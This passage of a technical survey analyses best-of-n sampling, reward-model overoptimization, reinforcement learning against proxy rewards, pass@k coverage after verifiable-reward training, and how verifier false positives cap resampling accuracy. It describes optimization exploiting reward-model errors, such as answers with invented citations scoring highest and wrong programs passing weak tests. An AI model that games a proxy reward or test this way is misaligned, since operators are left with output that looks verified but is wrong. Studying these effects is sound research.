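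Sriraman and Block also show that no method that only draws answers and looks up their proxy scores can do much better in the worst case. Their proof constructs a case where the reward model underrates a small set of excellent answers. The comparison policy picks from this set often, but a method that relies only on proxy scores cannot find it. Best-of-n matches this lower limit up to a logarithmic factor if the operator tunes n.

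The bound is of little use for predicting how well a particular reward model performs. If a reward model misorders a fifth of all pairs, n·e is above 1 at n = 6, and the bound no longer constrains the win rate, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. Yet the reward model with normal noise misorders a quarter of pairs and improves answers at every n. The bound has to hold for the worst arrangement of errors at a given e, and reward models differ mostly in how their errors are arranged.

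### Why the two verdicts are compatible

One analysis uses win rate, which measures how often an answer is better, and the other uses expected reward, which also measures by how much. If each flawed answer in the example with invented citations instead had a true reward of −100, perhaps because it gave dangerous medical advice, the true win rate would rise from 90% at n = 10 to 93% at n = 20. But the average true reward would fall from 0.53 to −0.15, slightly below the −0.10 of an unselected answer. Huang and colleagues' lower bound relies on rare answers with extreme rewards, which barely affect the win rate.

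The error measures also differ, and a low pairwise error doesn't guarantee a low mean squared error, or the reverse. Multiplying every score by a large positive constant leaves the ranking and the pairwise error unchanged but can make the mean squared error arbitrarily large. If most answers have almost the same true reward, tiny errors in their scores can put many pairs in the wrong order while the mean squared error stays close to zero.

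The two analyses agree when rewards only mark each response as right or wrong. The win rate against the reference policy is then one half plus half the gain in accuracy, so the same policy maximizes both. Both analyses find best-of-n with a well-chosen n optimal, up to logarithmic factors.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is usually the more natural goal, because people supply only comparisons and a true numerical reward may not exist. This is convincing for style, tone or helpfulness. An operator whose worst answers do far more harm than its best answers do good should still use expected reward, and should expect the best n to be smaller.

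### Selection over very large sets of outcomes

The problem becomes more extreme when a system can search far beyond what a reference policy would normally produce. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and picks the action with the highest expected proxy reward. They ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain to keep the result above a safety threshold.

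The lower bound is a product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other is 1/p, where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent can bring about any particular outcome. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain information on roughly a million alternatives, because the agent cannot know in advance which of them its environment will allow. With the same p, if the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimizing an unrelated reward gives close to 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits.

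The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward gives no information about another's. But reward models generalize between similar answers, and an extension of the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal rewards accounts for this only crudely. The theorem also concerns full optimization, whereas best-of-n can choose only among n answers sampled from the reference policy.

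A further theorem by Marklund and colleagues is closer to best-of-n. It covers optimization with a KL penalty, as in the tilted policy, that keeps the agent near a policy chosen without knowledge of the true reward or the environment. If the starting actions differ in true value, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive amount of optimization give a better result than no optimization. The theorem does not establish how much optimization is right, and it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so an operator with a particular reward model still has to measure when more optimization stops helping.

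## Best-of-n compared with reinforcement learning

In their gold-reward experiment, Gao and colleagues also optimized against the proxy reward models with reinforcement learning. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers from the current model, scores them, and makes a small update to the weights. Both methods used the same proxies and gold model, so their results can be compared directly.

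### The reinforcement learning curve

With d again the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning fits

R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward with respect to d is a − b·log d − b, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain in gold reward peaks there at b·exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, this factor is 4.

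The table compares the earlier best-of-n example (a = 0.8, b = 0.2) with a reinforcement learning curve that has a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. The coefficients are invented to show the shapes of the curves.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, reinforcement learning | Gold reward, best-of-n | n required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 16 |
| 4.00 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 147 |
| 10.00 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 60,000 |
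| 20.1 | 0.90 | −0.43 | 1.4 billion |

Reinforcement learning needs 4 nats of KL divergence here to match the gain that best-of-16 gets with 1.84, but its gain peaks later and higher. It also declines more slowly, with 61% of the maximum left at twice the distance of the peak, whereas best-of-n has none left at twice the distance of its own peak.

The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the reference policy. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite but extrapolates much worse. They also tried a power of d. The best fits had small exponents, which made the curve nearly the same as the logarithmic one but with an extra parameter.

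The reinforcement learning fits work with *a* held constant across proxy sizes and only *b* varying. In the example, lowering *b* from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the peak from 0.90 to 1.07 and moves it from 20 to 35 nats. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore justify much longer training.

### Gold reward against KL and against proxy reward

Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward, so it would have done better in this setup if training were stopped at the right moment. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, and other settings might have given different curves.

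Best-of-n chooses from the reference policy's own answers, and multiplying n by ten adds only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence from that policy. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the model can keep moving away from the reference policy. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps would give about a hundred times the divergence.

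Some of this movement may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Great question", and training makes every answer open that way but changes nothing else. This adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence. But a small change aimed at the right behaviour can matter a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works well for tracking one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

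*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* cites earlier work in which best-of-n often had a higher win rate than KL-regularized reinforcement learning at the same divergence from the reference policy. This comparison is fair if the aim is to stay close to that policy, but it does not show which method gives better answers when each runs at its own best setting.

Newer gold-reward data cover reinforcement learning only in an idealized form. Aouad and colleagues' law for the number of comparisons also fits the tilted policy, which is the exact optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. But they computed this policy by reweighting stored answers rather than training a model, so their data provide little evidence about what happens during a real training run.

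### What a KL penalty changed

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on the divergence the model had reached. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward, widening the gap between them. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

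Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO is also itself designed to keep each update close to a recent version of the model, though not to the reference policy. This slowed the growth of the KL divergence and, for reasons they do not know, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

The reinforcement learning curve also gives a prediction for training in stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh human feedback for each stage. If k stages each cover a distance d/k with the same a and b, and the distances add up, the total gain is

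d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

which exceeds the gain of a single run by b·d·log k. In the example, four stages would raise the gain at d = 4.48 from 0.90 to 2.14. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short.

### Reach and cost

Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to match the 10 nats of divergence that OpenAI typically reached with reinforcement learning. The two methods differ most on rare answers. An answer that the reference policy gives once in a million draws remains rare even under best-of-1,000. Reinforcement learning can in principle make it the usual answer, at a divergence of about 13.8 nats, but only if the answer turns up during training or the policy learns the same behaviour from more common answers.

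The number of queries determines whether reinforcement learning or best-of-n takes less compute in total, because training happens only once. Stiennon and colleagues spent 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning. If one answer takes one GPU-second, best-of-64 uses 63 extra GPU-seconds per query and would reach that total after about 440,000 queries. This rough estimate assumes that both methods give equally good answers and that scoring takes no compute. For a small evaluation or a few hard problems, best-of-n takes much less compute. According to Lambert's textbook, the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which spend extra compute on each query, often use related techniques.

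### The WebGPT comparison

Nakano and colleagues used human judges to compare the methods. Both started from a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human demonstrations of web browsing. Reinforcement learning had a win rate of 58% against this starting model, and best-of-64 had a win rate of 68%. These win rates correspond to reward differences of about 0.32 and 0.75 under the function σ.

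The two methods differed in more than how they optimized the reward model. Each of the 64 attempts could search the web separately, so best-of-64 could visit many more sites, and its answer was chosen after every attempt had gathered its information. It also used far more compute per question. Nakano and colleagues give two further possible reasons for the result. Their reward model was trained mainly on answers from the starting model and from best-of-n, so it may have been more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n also needs no hyperparameter tuning, unlike reinforcement learning.

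Adjusting the starting model's training length and sampling temperature also closed much of the gap that had first appeared between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning. Comparing against a poorly tuned baseline would have overstated the benefit of reinforcement learning.

Applying best-of-n to the model trained with reinforcement learning gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. Both steps optimized the same reward model, so they may have exploited the same errors. Reinforcement learning also made the answers less varied, which leaves fewer distinct answers to choose from.

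### Reward models that suit one method better

Best-of-n needs only a correct ranking of the answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the model being trained is likely to produce. The time needed for a fixed improvement has a lower bound proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so the bound is ten times higher if the variance is 1,000 times smaller.

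A perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model more slowly than a less accurate one that better separates the language model's answers. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward itself. The proofs assume exact gradients, and some also assume a separate adjustable parameter for every answer. Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model can have high variance for one language model and low variance for another, so results from one pairing may not predict which method would work better with a different pairing.

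### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Training can also aim at the output distribution of best-of-n itself, so that a single draw replaces a batch. Three methods from 2024 do this: BOND, BoNBoN and variational best-of-n. Without ties, the target is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the answer's rank. Minimizing the KL divergence of the trained policy from this target is the same as maximizing

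(n − 1) × (average of log u over the trained policy's answers) − KL(trained policy from reference).

Variational best-of-n is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the logarithm of an answer's rank, u, replaces its score as the reward. The penalty has a weight of 1/(n − 1) relative to the reward, or 1/63 to imitate best-of-64. Counting how many reference answers to the same prompt score lower gives an estimate of u.

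Averaging over best-of-n's answers instead gives the divergence in the opposite direction, and minimizing it is ordinary supervised training on the winning answers. BOND combines the two directions. BoNBoN combines supervised training on the winning answers with a loss that compares the best and worst answers in each batch.

A model that successfully imitates best-of-64 needs one sample per query instead of 64, and no reward model at inference. Training can also reach values of n that direct sampling cannot. The best of four answers, each the best of four, is the best of 16. A model could therefore learn to imitate best-of-4, then best-of-4 applied to its own new answers, and so on. After eight rounds it would match best-of-65,536, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model, though each round would add some imitation error. BOND uses rounds of this kind.

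Exact imitation also copies the effects of reward model errors. If one answer in a thousand contains an invented citation and gets a top score, a perfect imitator of best-of-1,000 would give such an answer 63% of the time. But using ranks limits the influence of a single extreme score, which reinforcement learning on raw scores does not. Moving an answer from the 99.9th percentile to the very top raises log u by only 0.001, however large its score.

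These conclusions follow from the objective, and a model trained to imitate best-of-n could behave differently on new prompts. Gui and colleagues' experiments with Pythia do not resolve this, because they treated the reward model's scores as true quality and so could not detect overoptimization of that model.

### Verifiable rewards and repeated sampling

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier replaces the reward model and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This training clearly raises accuracy on a single answer, but researchers dispute whether the trained model can also solve problems that the base model, the reference policy here, would not solve in many attempts. They test this by comparing the two models' coverage with k answers per problem, called pass@k.

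Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at larger k. The pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model had solved 25 problems on which its accuracy was below 5%, and it gave valid reasoning in at least one answer to 24 of them.

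In the paper's own training runs, accuracy at k = 1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage at k = 256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Adding a small KL penalty left accuracy at k = 1 about the same but made coverage at k = 128 much lower. Raising the sampling temperature to restore variety in the answers helped a little, but the trained model still trailed the base model. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the comparison on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and again found better accuracy without better coverage at large k.

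It is less clear how often the curves really cross. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compares both models on the same problems and requires statistical evidence of a gain at one k and a loss at a larger one. The curves appeared to cross for all four models it retested from the study by Yue and colleagues, but three of the four failed this test. The fourth passed narrowly, but not after correction for the number of tests.

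Failing to detect a crossing is weak evidence that none exists. In one comparison with 1,000 problems and 256 answers from each model per problem, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size. Adding problems would raise that chance far more than drawing more answers per problem.

Limits on answer length can also determine the result of the comparison, because answers that are cut off usually count as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, its trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing at this limit, an apparent but unsupported crossing at 16,000 tokens, and a supported one at 32,000.

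The study's cleanest comparison uses 1,060 competition problems, with any overlap with DeepScaleR's training problems removed, and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Differences are the trained model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, loss begins between k = 11 and 61 |
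| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, loss begins between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The two smaller models do get worse at large k, but by much less than they improve at k = 1. Long training did not prevent a crossing for ProRL, which is short for prolonged reinforcement learning. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and drew up to 4,096 answers for each of 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

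### Problems gained and problems lost

A coverage curve shows only the balance between problems that training gains and problems it loses. In one example from Yang's study, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one 105 times and the other never. On average, training improved results on hard problems. The loss at large k came from the 2 to 3% of problems that the base model could solve but on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

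A shortage of correct examples during training helps explain such losses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when no sampled answer to a problem is correct, training has no successful reasoning to reinforce. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time, but 256 attempts by the base model would include at least one correct answer 92% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on such problems. In its tests on 3,000 prompts, keeping the model close to the base distribution on those problems preserved the rare correct answers.

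There is also evidence that training can extend coverage. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that a non-trivial fraction of the problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Some of these gains could be due to chance. A model with a 1 in 1,000 success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so a second run of the base model would also solve some of these problems. The study's stronger result is that training only on the hardest group of problems raised coverage at k = 256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while training on easier groups could lower it. The choice of training problems may therefore affect coverage more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

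Results also vary by task. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that trained models could still solve about 93 to 99% of the problems their base models could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model ProRL solved 96% of the questions in one attempt and its base model 12%. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and its base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%.

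The base model's extra coverage helps only if the scorer can pick out a correct answer that may appear once in hundreds of draws. The RL-trained model is usually the better source of candidates when there are few draws or the scorer is weak, but both models are worth testing when there are many draws and the verifier is reliable.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model specifically for best-of-n, an idea that Nakano and colleagues left for future work in 2021. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses the decline in best-of-n quality at large n after training with verifiable rewards. Its method maximizes the expected highest reward among k answers instead of the average reward of one answer. A policy then gains little from making a common correct answer more common, and more from keeping several different approaches that might succeed. The study reports that this training needs a continuous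 reward to work well, so a verifier that gives only 1 or 0 may not be enough.

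## Why verifier false positives cap accuracy

If a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, the accuracy of resampling on a task levels off below 100%, no matter how many samples the model generates.

### The ceiling for one task

Three probabilities determine the result on a single task:

- p, the chance that one draw from the reference policy is correct;
- s, the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer;
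- f, the false-positive rate, which is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

One attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability ps and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. The verifier therefore accepts an attempt with probability A = ps + (1 − p)f. Attempt j takes place only if the verifier rejected all the earlier ones, which has probability (1 − A)^(j−1). Adding up k attempts gives

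P(correct answer within k attempts) = ps · [1 + (1 − A) + … + (1 − A)^(k−1)] = (ps/A) · [1 − (1 − A)^k].

The last bracket is the probability that the verifier accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The other factor,

ps/A = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

is the probability that an accepted answer is correct. It does not contain k, so it is the ceiling. Iyengar proves the same formula for a random pick among the accepted answers in a batch. The proof assumes that answers to the same task are independent draws, and near-duplicate answers would violate this.

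When a verifier accepts an answer, the answer's odds of being correct rise by a factor of s/f, where s is the verifier's true-positive rate and f is its false-positive rate. With s = 1 and f = 0.05, that factor is 20. If 80% of sampled answers are correct (p = 0.8), the odds rise from 4:1 to 80:1, which caps accuracy at 98.8%. If 1% are correct (p = 0.01), the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which caps accuracy at 16.8%. Raising that cap to 95% would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,900.

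If f is positive, rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling, because every extra draw gives another wrong answer a chance to pass. Halving s lowers the ceiling as much as doubling f. On the task with p = 0.01, reducing s from 1 to 0.5 lowers it from 16.8% to 9.2%. Stroebl and colleagues consider rejected correct answers less of a problem than accepted wrong ones, because the operator can keep drawing until a correct answer passes. This is true if f = 0, since the ceiling is then 100% for any s above zero.

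The ceiling may not be visible with few attempts. Iyengar shows that false positives reduce the chance of success within k attempts by at most k·f, compared with a verifier that has the same s but no false positives. If f = 0.001, the reduction over ten attempts is at most one percentage point. A verifier can therefore look almost perfect in a trial with a small k, even if its errors would dominate at k = 10,000.

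### Best-of-n with an accept-or-reject score

Best-of-n has the same limit if the verifier gives only 1 or 0 and the operator breaks ties at random. The winner is correct with probability ps/A when at least one answer passes, and with probability p(1 − s)/(1 − A) when none does. Overall accuracy is

(ps/A) · [1 − (1 − A)ⁿ] + (1 − A)ⁿ · p(1 − s)/(1 − A).

At n = 1 this equals p. As n grows, the second term goes to zero and accuracy approaches ps/A, which is higher than p whenever s > f. If s = 1, every rejected answer is wrong, so the second term is zero at every n and best-of-n has the same accuracy as resampling with k = n. With a learned scorer that gives finer scores, the limit is the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are correct.

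When a verifier only accepts or rejects answers, drawing more after the first acceptance cannot improve the result. In Iyengar's simulation on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success rate as using the full budget, while using 5 to 25% less.

### Easy and hard tasks together

Suppose a verifier has s = 1 and f = 0.05, and 80% of the operator's tasks are easy (p = 0.8) and 20% are hard (p = 0.01). The operator can't tell which are which. The payoff in the table is 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

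| Attempts allowed (k) | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong share of accepted answers | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2% | 1.8% | 34.0% | 2.7% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 76.5% | 2.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 3.8% | 17.2% | 4.6% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 79.9% | 5.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 80.6% | 8.6% | 10.8% | 9.7% | 0.46 |
| No limit | 82.4% | 17.6% | 0% | 17.6% | 0.12 |

For any k, 1.2% of accepted answers on easy tasks are wrong, compared with 83.2% on hard tasks. But as k grows, a larger share of accepted answers comes from hard tasks, because the first attempt produces an accepted answer on 81% of easy tasks and only 6% of hard ones. The chance that a task is hard rises from 20% before any attempts to 55% after one rejection and 86% after two. In a set of 100 tasks, all the attempts after the third add about 3 correct answers and 14 wrong ones.

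An audit of first attempts would overstate the ceiling. It would find that 97.3% of accepted answers were correct, and putting the average p of 0.642 into the ceiling formula gives the same figure. The true ceiling is 82.4%, because each task has its own ceiling and, with unlimited attempts, every task counts equally in the average. An operator has to measure accuracy task by task to estimate the true ceiling.

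### The best number of attempts when wrong answers are costly

Let c be the harm from a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. If we ignore the compute used, another attempt at a task is worthwhile on average when ps > c(1 − p)f. Equivalently, an accepted answer on that task must be correct with probability above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. In the example, easy tasks meet this threshold at every attempt, and hard tasks never do.

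If the operator knew p for a task, the best policy would therefore be either no attempts or unlimited attempts. A finite number is best only because the operator does not know whether the task is hard, and each rejection makes that more likely. In the example, allowing a second attempt raises the mean payoff by 0.08, and allowing a third lowers it by 0.01. An operator who could recognize the hard tasks in advance, skip them, and make unlimited attempts at the others would get 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the best fixed k.

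The best k in this example is 3 for c = 1 and 2 for c = 4 or c = 8. If c is above about 36, even one attempt has a negative average payoff, so giving no answer is best. If c = 0, more attempts never reduce the payoff, so a curve that counts only correct answers will not show when to stop.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule for dividing a shared budget of attempts among many tasks. The rule makes one attempt at each open task in turn and drops a task once the verifier accepts an answer. The paper proves that, for a large pool of tasks of varying difficulty, moving on after every rejection gives the most accepted correct answers per attempt, provided that s > f. In the example, one attempt at each of 1,000 new tasks gives 642 correct and 18 wrong accepted answers. Working on each task until the verifier accepts an answer takes 4.35 attempts on average,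 so the same 1,000 attempts cover only about 230 tasks and give 189 correct and 41 wrong answers.

The theorem counts correct answers but does not penalize wrong ones, so the operator still needs the payoff calculation to decide when to give up on a task. Meir and colleagues recommend sending tasks that a small model fails to solve to a larger model. This fits the example, since the small model's accepted answers are probably unreliable on a task with two rejections.

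### The HumanEval and MBPP experiments

Stroebl and colleagues measured such ceilings on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, in a study first posted in November 2024. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the truth, so a false positive is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP. The models ranged from small open ones such as Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o, the most accurate in the study.

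One false positive was a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list. It also rounded them down to integers, but passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another function sorted number words but dropped duplicates. Some disagreements are less clear-cut. For one task, the extended tests expect an empty list for empty input and reject a program that raises an error instead, although the task description can be ambiguous about such cases.

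Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had a larger share of incorrect programs among those the verifier accepted. The relation was close to linear and held across model families. If a weaker model's accepted programs are correct less often than single unverified answers from GPT-4o, the weaker model cannot match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy by resampling, however many samples it draws. This was true of some models on HumanEval+, and the results on MBPP+ were similar.

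The ceiling formula predicts this pattern even if s and f are the same for every model, because a lower p means a lower ceiling. Under the same formula, a weaker model can sometimes catch up. With s = 1 and f = 0.05, a model that is correct on 22% of attempts at a task has a ceiling of 85%, so with enough attempts it matches a model that is correct 85% of the time. Catching up is harder on a whole benchmark, because the tasks the weaker model almost always fails lower its average ceiling.

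The measured ceilings are least certain for the weakest models. Command Light, the least capable Cohere model, produced no passing program for a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks in 1,000 attempts at each. The main estimates exclude these tasks, but the study also reports bounds that assume either all or none of the eventual passing programs would be correct.

To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues assigned a reward of 1 for a correct program, a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a false positive, and 0 if no program passed. They shuffled the 200 stored programs for each task 1,000 times and averaged the reward for every limit on attempts up to 200. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. The calculation had no penalty for computation, so false positives alone explain the low limits. GPT-4o's average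 reward barely changed with the limit, because it solved most tasks on the first attempts and had little to gain from more.

They explain these results with a model in which tasks are either easy or hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, the fitted values are 58% easy tasks with p = 0.87, 42% hard tasks with p = 0.13, s = 1, and f = 0.25. With these values, the best k is 3 if the penalty for a false positive is 0.7, 2 if it is 1, and 1 if it is 2. At a penalty of 10, almost every language model in the study did best by making no attempt.

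False positives also tended to be less readable, which the tests do not measure. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models to follow a naming convention, keep lines short or comment every line. Programs that passed only the original tests followed these instructions less often than programs that passed both sets, for every model and on all four measures of readability. An operator who sets c by the cost of fixing a bug may therefore set it slightly too low.

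### Limits of the claim

The ceiling is below 100% only if the false positive rate f stays above zero. Stronger tests reduce f and raise the ceiling, so the measured values depend on the test suite as much as on the model. Proof checkers largely avoid the problem, because a false positive requires a bug in the checker or a formal statement that does not express the intended problem.

Most of the effect in the experiments came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks analysed, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. When only these tasks were counted, the relation between a model's accuracy and the share of its accepted programs that were wrong was stronger. Improving the tests for these tasks would therefore raise the average accuracy ceiling more than adding a few tests to every task.

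Iyengar also found an uneven pattern on CodeContests, where the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few. Accuracy approaches the ceiling exponentially fast in the number of attempts if f is bounded away from zero on every task. The approach can be much slower when f is near zero on many tasks, so thousands of attempts may still help.

The finding that the best k is 5 or less also does not hold for every model and cost. The wrong share rose steeply with k for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, whose best k was much higher, especially at low costs. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they offer no evidence about which cost applies in any real deployment.

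People wrote the tests in this study, and after inconsistent tasks were removed, the tests never rejected a correct program. In practice, a language model often has to write the tests, and those tests may reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones. The study did not measure this. Its rankings are also weak evidence about newer models, because many of these short tasks are easy for them. The formula still applies to newer models, but p, s and f must be measured again.

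Checking an answer more than once helps only if it raises s/f, so rerunning the same deterministic tests does not help. Iyengar compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen language-model judge with the majority of nine verdicts obtained the same way. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and the average ceiling rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. A majority vote cannot remove an error that most judges share, and a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

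### Stronger models and fixed tests

In October 2026, Iyengar reported replicating the link between model accuracy and false positives on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests. Iyengar and the original study, by Stroebl and colleagues, measure different quantities, so their numbers appear to contradict each other. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar measures f, the chance that a wrong answer passes, which rises as models improve. On HumanEval+, f is 1.5% for Vicuna 7B and 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with single-attempt accuracy is 0.97 across 17 models. On MBPP+, the correlation is 0.95 across 10 models.

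Both trends can hold at once. Suppose a weak model is correct on 10% of attempts and has f = 0.015, while a strong one is correct on 85% and has f = 0.31. With s = 1, their accuracy ceilings are 88% and 95%. A wrong answer from the strong model is about 20 times as likely to pass, but the strong model produces far fewer wrong answers.

The earlier study speculated that weaker models write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests because they understand the tasks less well. The new figures suggest that the number of wrong programs matters more, since any one wrong program from a weak model is unlikely to pass. A larger share of strong models' failures may be near misses, such as programs that miss one edge case. Their failures may also be concentrated on tasks with poor tests, which would raise their f even if their wrong programs were no harder to catch.

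The HumanEval and MBPP results come from re-analyzing samples that Stroebl and colleagues released, so they are not independent confirmation. For the newer CodeContests evidence, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from a different public collection on both the public tests and the full test set. The false-positive rate again rose with accuracy, but the comparison included only three models.

For verifiers that give a numerical score, the rise depended on the acceptance threshold. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500 answers from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's for 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. This reduced the count to 9 of 19, about what would be expected by chance. The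 larger model's answers scored higher overall, whether correct or wrong, so separate thresholds removed the difference, but pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust.

An operator who changes the reference policy therefore has to measure f again, even if the verifier stays the same. If the operator in the example replaced the weak model with the strong one but kept f = 0.015, the formula would predict that 0.3% of accepted answers are wrong, while the actual share would be 5.2%.

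### Answers that took more attempts to find

In the mixed example, an answer that passes late is more likely to be wrong than one that passes early. Rao, Yu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of training data selection. Qwen3-8B, an open model, generated up to eight answers per problem, and the verifier compared each final answer with a reference. The researchers then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer.

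Three mathematics PhDs checked 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group. The table gives the percentage that each evaluator marked wrong.

| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
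| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The increase from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance (95% interval of roughly 8 to 34 percentage points), but with 100 answers per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could be. The first group excludes problems on which both initial answers passed. These are probably the easiest, so the percentage of false positives among all accepted answers may be lower than 28%.

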